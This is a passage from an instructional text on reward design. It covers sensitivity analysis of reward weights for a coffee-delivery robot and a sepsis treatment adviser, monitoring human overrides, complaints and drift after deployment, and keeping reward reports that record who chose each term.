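Sam's swing weights put s at 12, so the robot should drive normally. But the example with Bradley–Terry scores put s at 15, the value at which the best driving style changes. The report to the office should therefore say that the choice between normal and very slow driving isn't settled.

The probabilities matter just as much. If normal driving spills 25% of the time instead of 20%, its expected penalty is 5 + 0.25s and it is never the best choice. Hurrying is better when s is below 12.5, and driving very slowly is better above that. The designer should measure how often spills happen before asking Sam any more questions.

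The sepsis adviser has too many states for a table like this. Its designers can instead vary a weight, such as the value given to survival on dialysis, which decided between two treatments in the earlier example. They can retrain the policy at each setting and report how many patients would get a different dose, and which ones. Retraining changes some recommendations by chance, so they also need to retrain several times without changing the weight. If 12% of doses change when the weight changes and 10% change when it doesn't, the weight has little effect. For a patient whose recommendation depends on a disputed weight, the program should show the doctor both options.

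### Monitoring overrides, complaints and drift

After deployment, the most convenient warning sign is how often people overrule the system. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report the distance driven per *disengagement*, which is when the car leaves autonomous mode or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that this figure does not account for how difficult the driving was or what the driver prevented. They suggest reading it together with distance per collision, because a cautious driver who takes over early makes the car look worse on the first measure and better on the second.

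A hospital should likewise compare overrides of the sepsis adviser with patients' outcomes. Fewer overrides could mean better advice, or doctors who have stopped checking it. When doctors do overrule it, the program can ask them to choose one of three reasons:

- the patient's data were wrong or incomplete
- the predicted effect of the treatment seemed wrong
- the prediction seemed right, but the doctor or patient had different priorities

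Only the last reason suggests a problem with the weights, and it should prompt new trade-off questions. The other two require better data or a better model.

Reviewers also need to know how much the numbers vary by chance. If doctors normally override 20 of 200 recommendations a week, the standard deviation of the weekly count is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4. A week with 24 overrides is unremarkable, but one with 35 needs an explanation.

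Serious accidents are too rare to monitor this way. Suppose the office allows the coffee robot 0.01 collisions a day. A robot with twice that rate would have a 14% chance of having no collisions in its first 100 days. A robot with exactly the permitted rate would have a 5% chance of having none even in 300 days. The office will learn more quickly by counting emergency stops, light contacts and near misses.

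Complaints can reveal objectives that nobody listed, but only if everyone affected can complain. A phone number on the robot lets passers-by who don't have the app report a problem. One complaint about something new, such as a robot that blocks a wheelchair ramp, may deserve more attention than twenty about a known problem, such as lukewarm coffee.

*Drift* is a change in conditions after the designer has tested the system. The hospital might admit older patients or change how it measures lactate, and the office might move Sam's team to another floor. Every few months, reviewers should compare recent data with the original data and check whether events still happen as often as the system predicts. They should also compare each proxy with a more direct measure of its objective, and ask a sample of people the trade-off questions again, because preferences change too.

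### Recording who chose each term

These tests work poorly if nobody remembers why a weight has its value. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a drive. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose that developers keep a public document covering a system's goals, known ways of failing, stakeholders and means of redress. The document would also list the events that trigger a review and log every change. Their most useful suggestion may be to record the measures that designers considered and rejected, since these are the first things to check when something goes wrong.

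A designer can add the name or role of whoever chose each term. Part of the coffee robot's record might read:

| Term | Value | Who chose it, and why | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill | 12 minutes of waiting | Regular customers, through trade-off questions | New answers fall below 10 or above 15 |
| Collisions | At most 0.01 expected a day | The building's safety manager, after a risk assessment | Any injury, or a rise in near misses |
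| Noise | Left out | The designer, because nobody complained during the trial | Any complaint from someone who works near the route |

With a record like this, a complaint about noise goes to someone who can change the reward and can see that the designer left noise out deliberately. After any change, the reviewer should repeat all the checks, since a new term can make the reward misrank a case that the old one ranked correctly.
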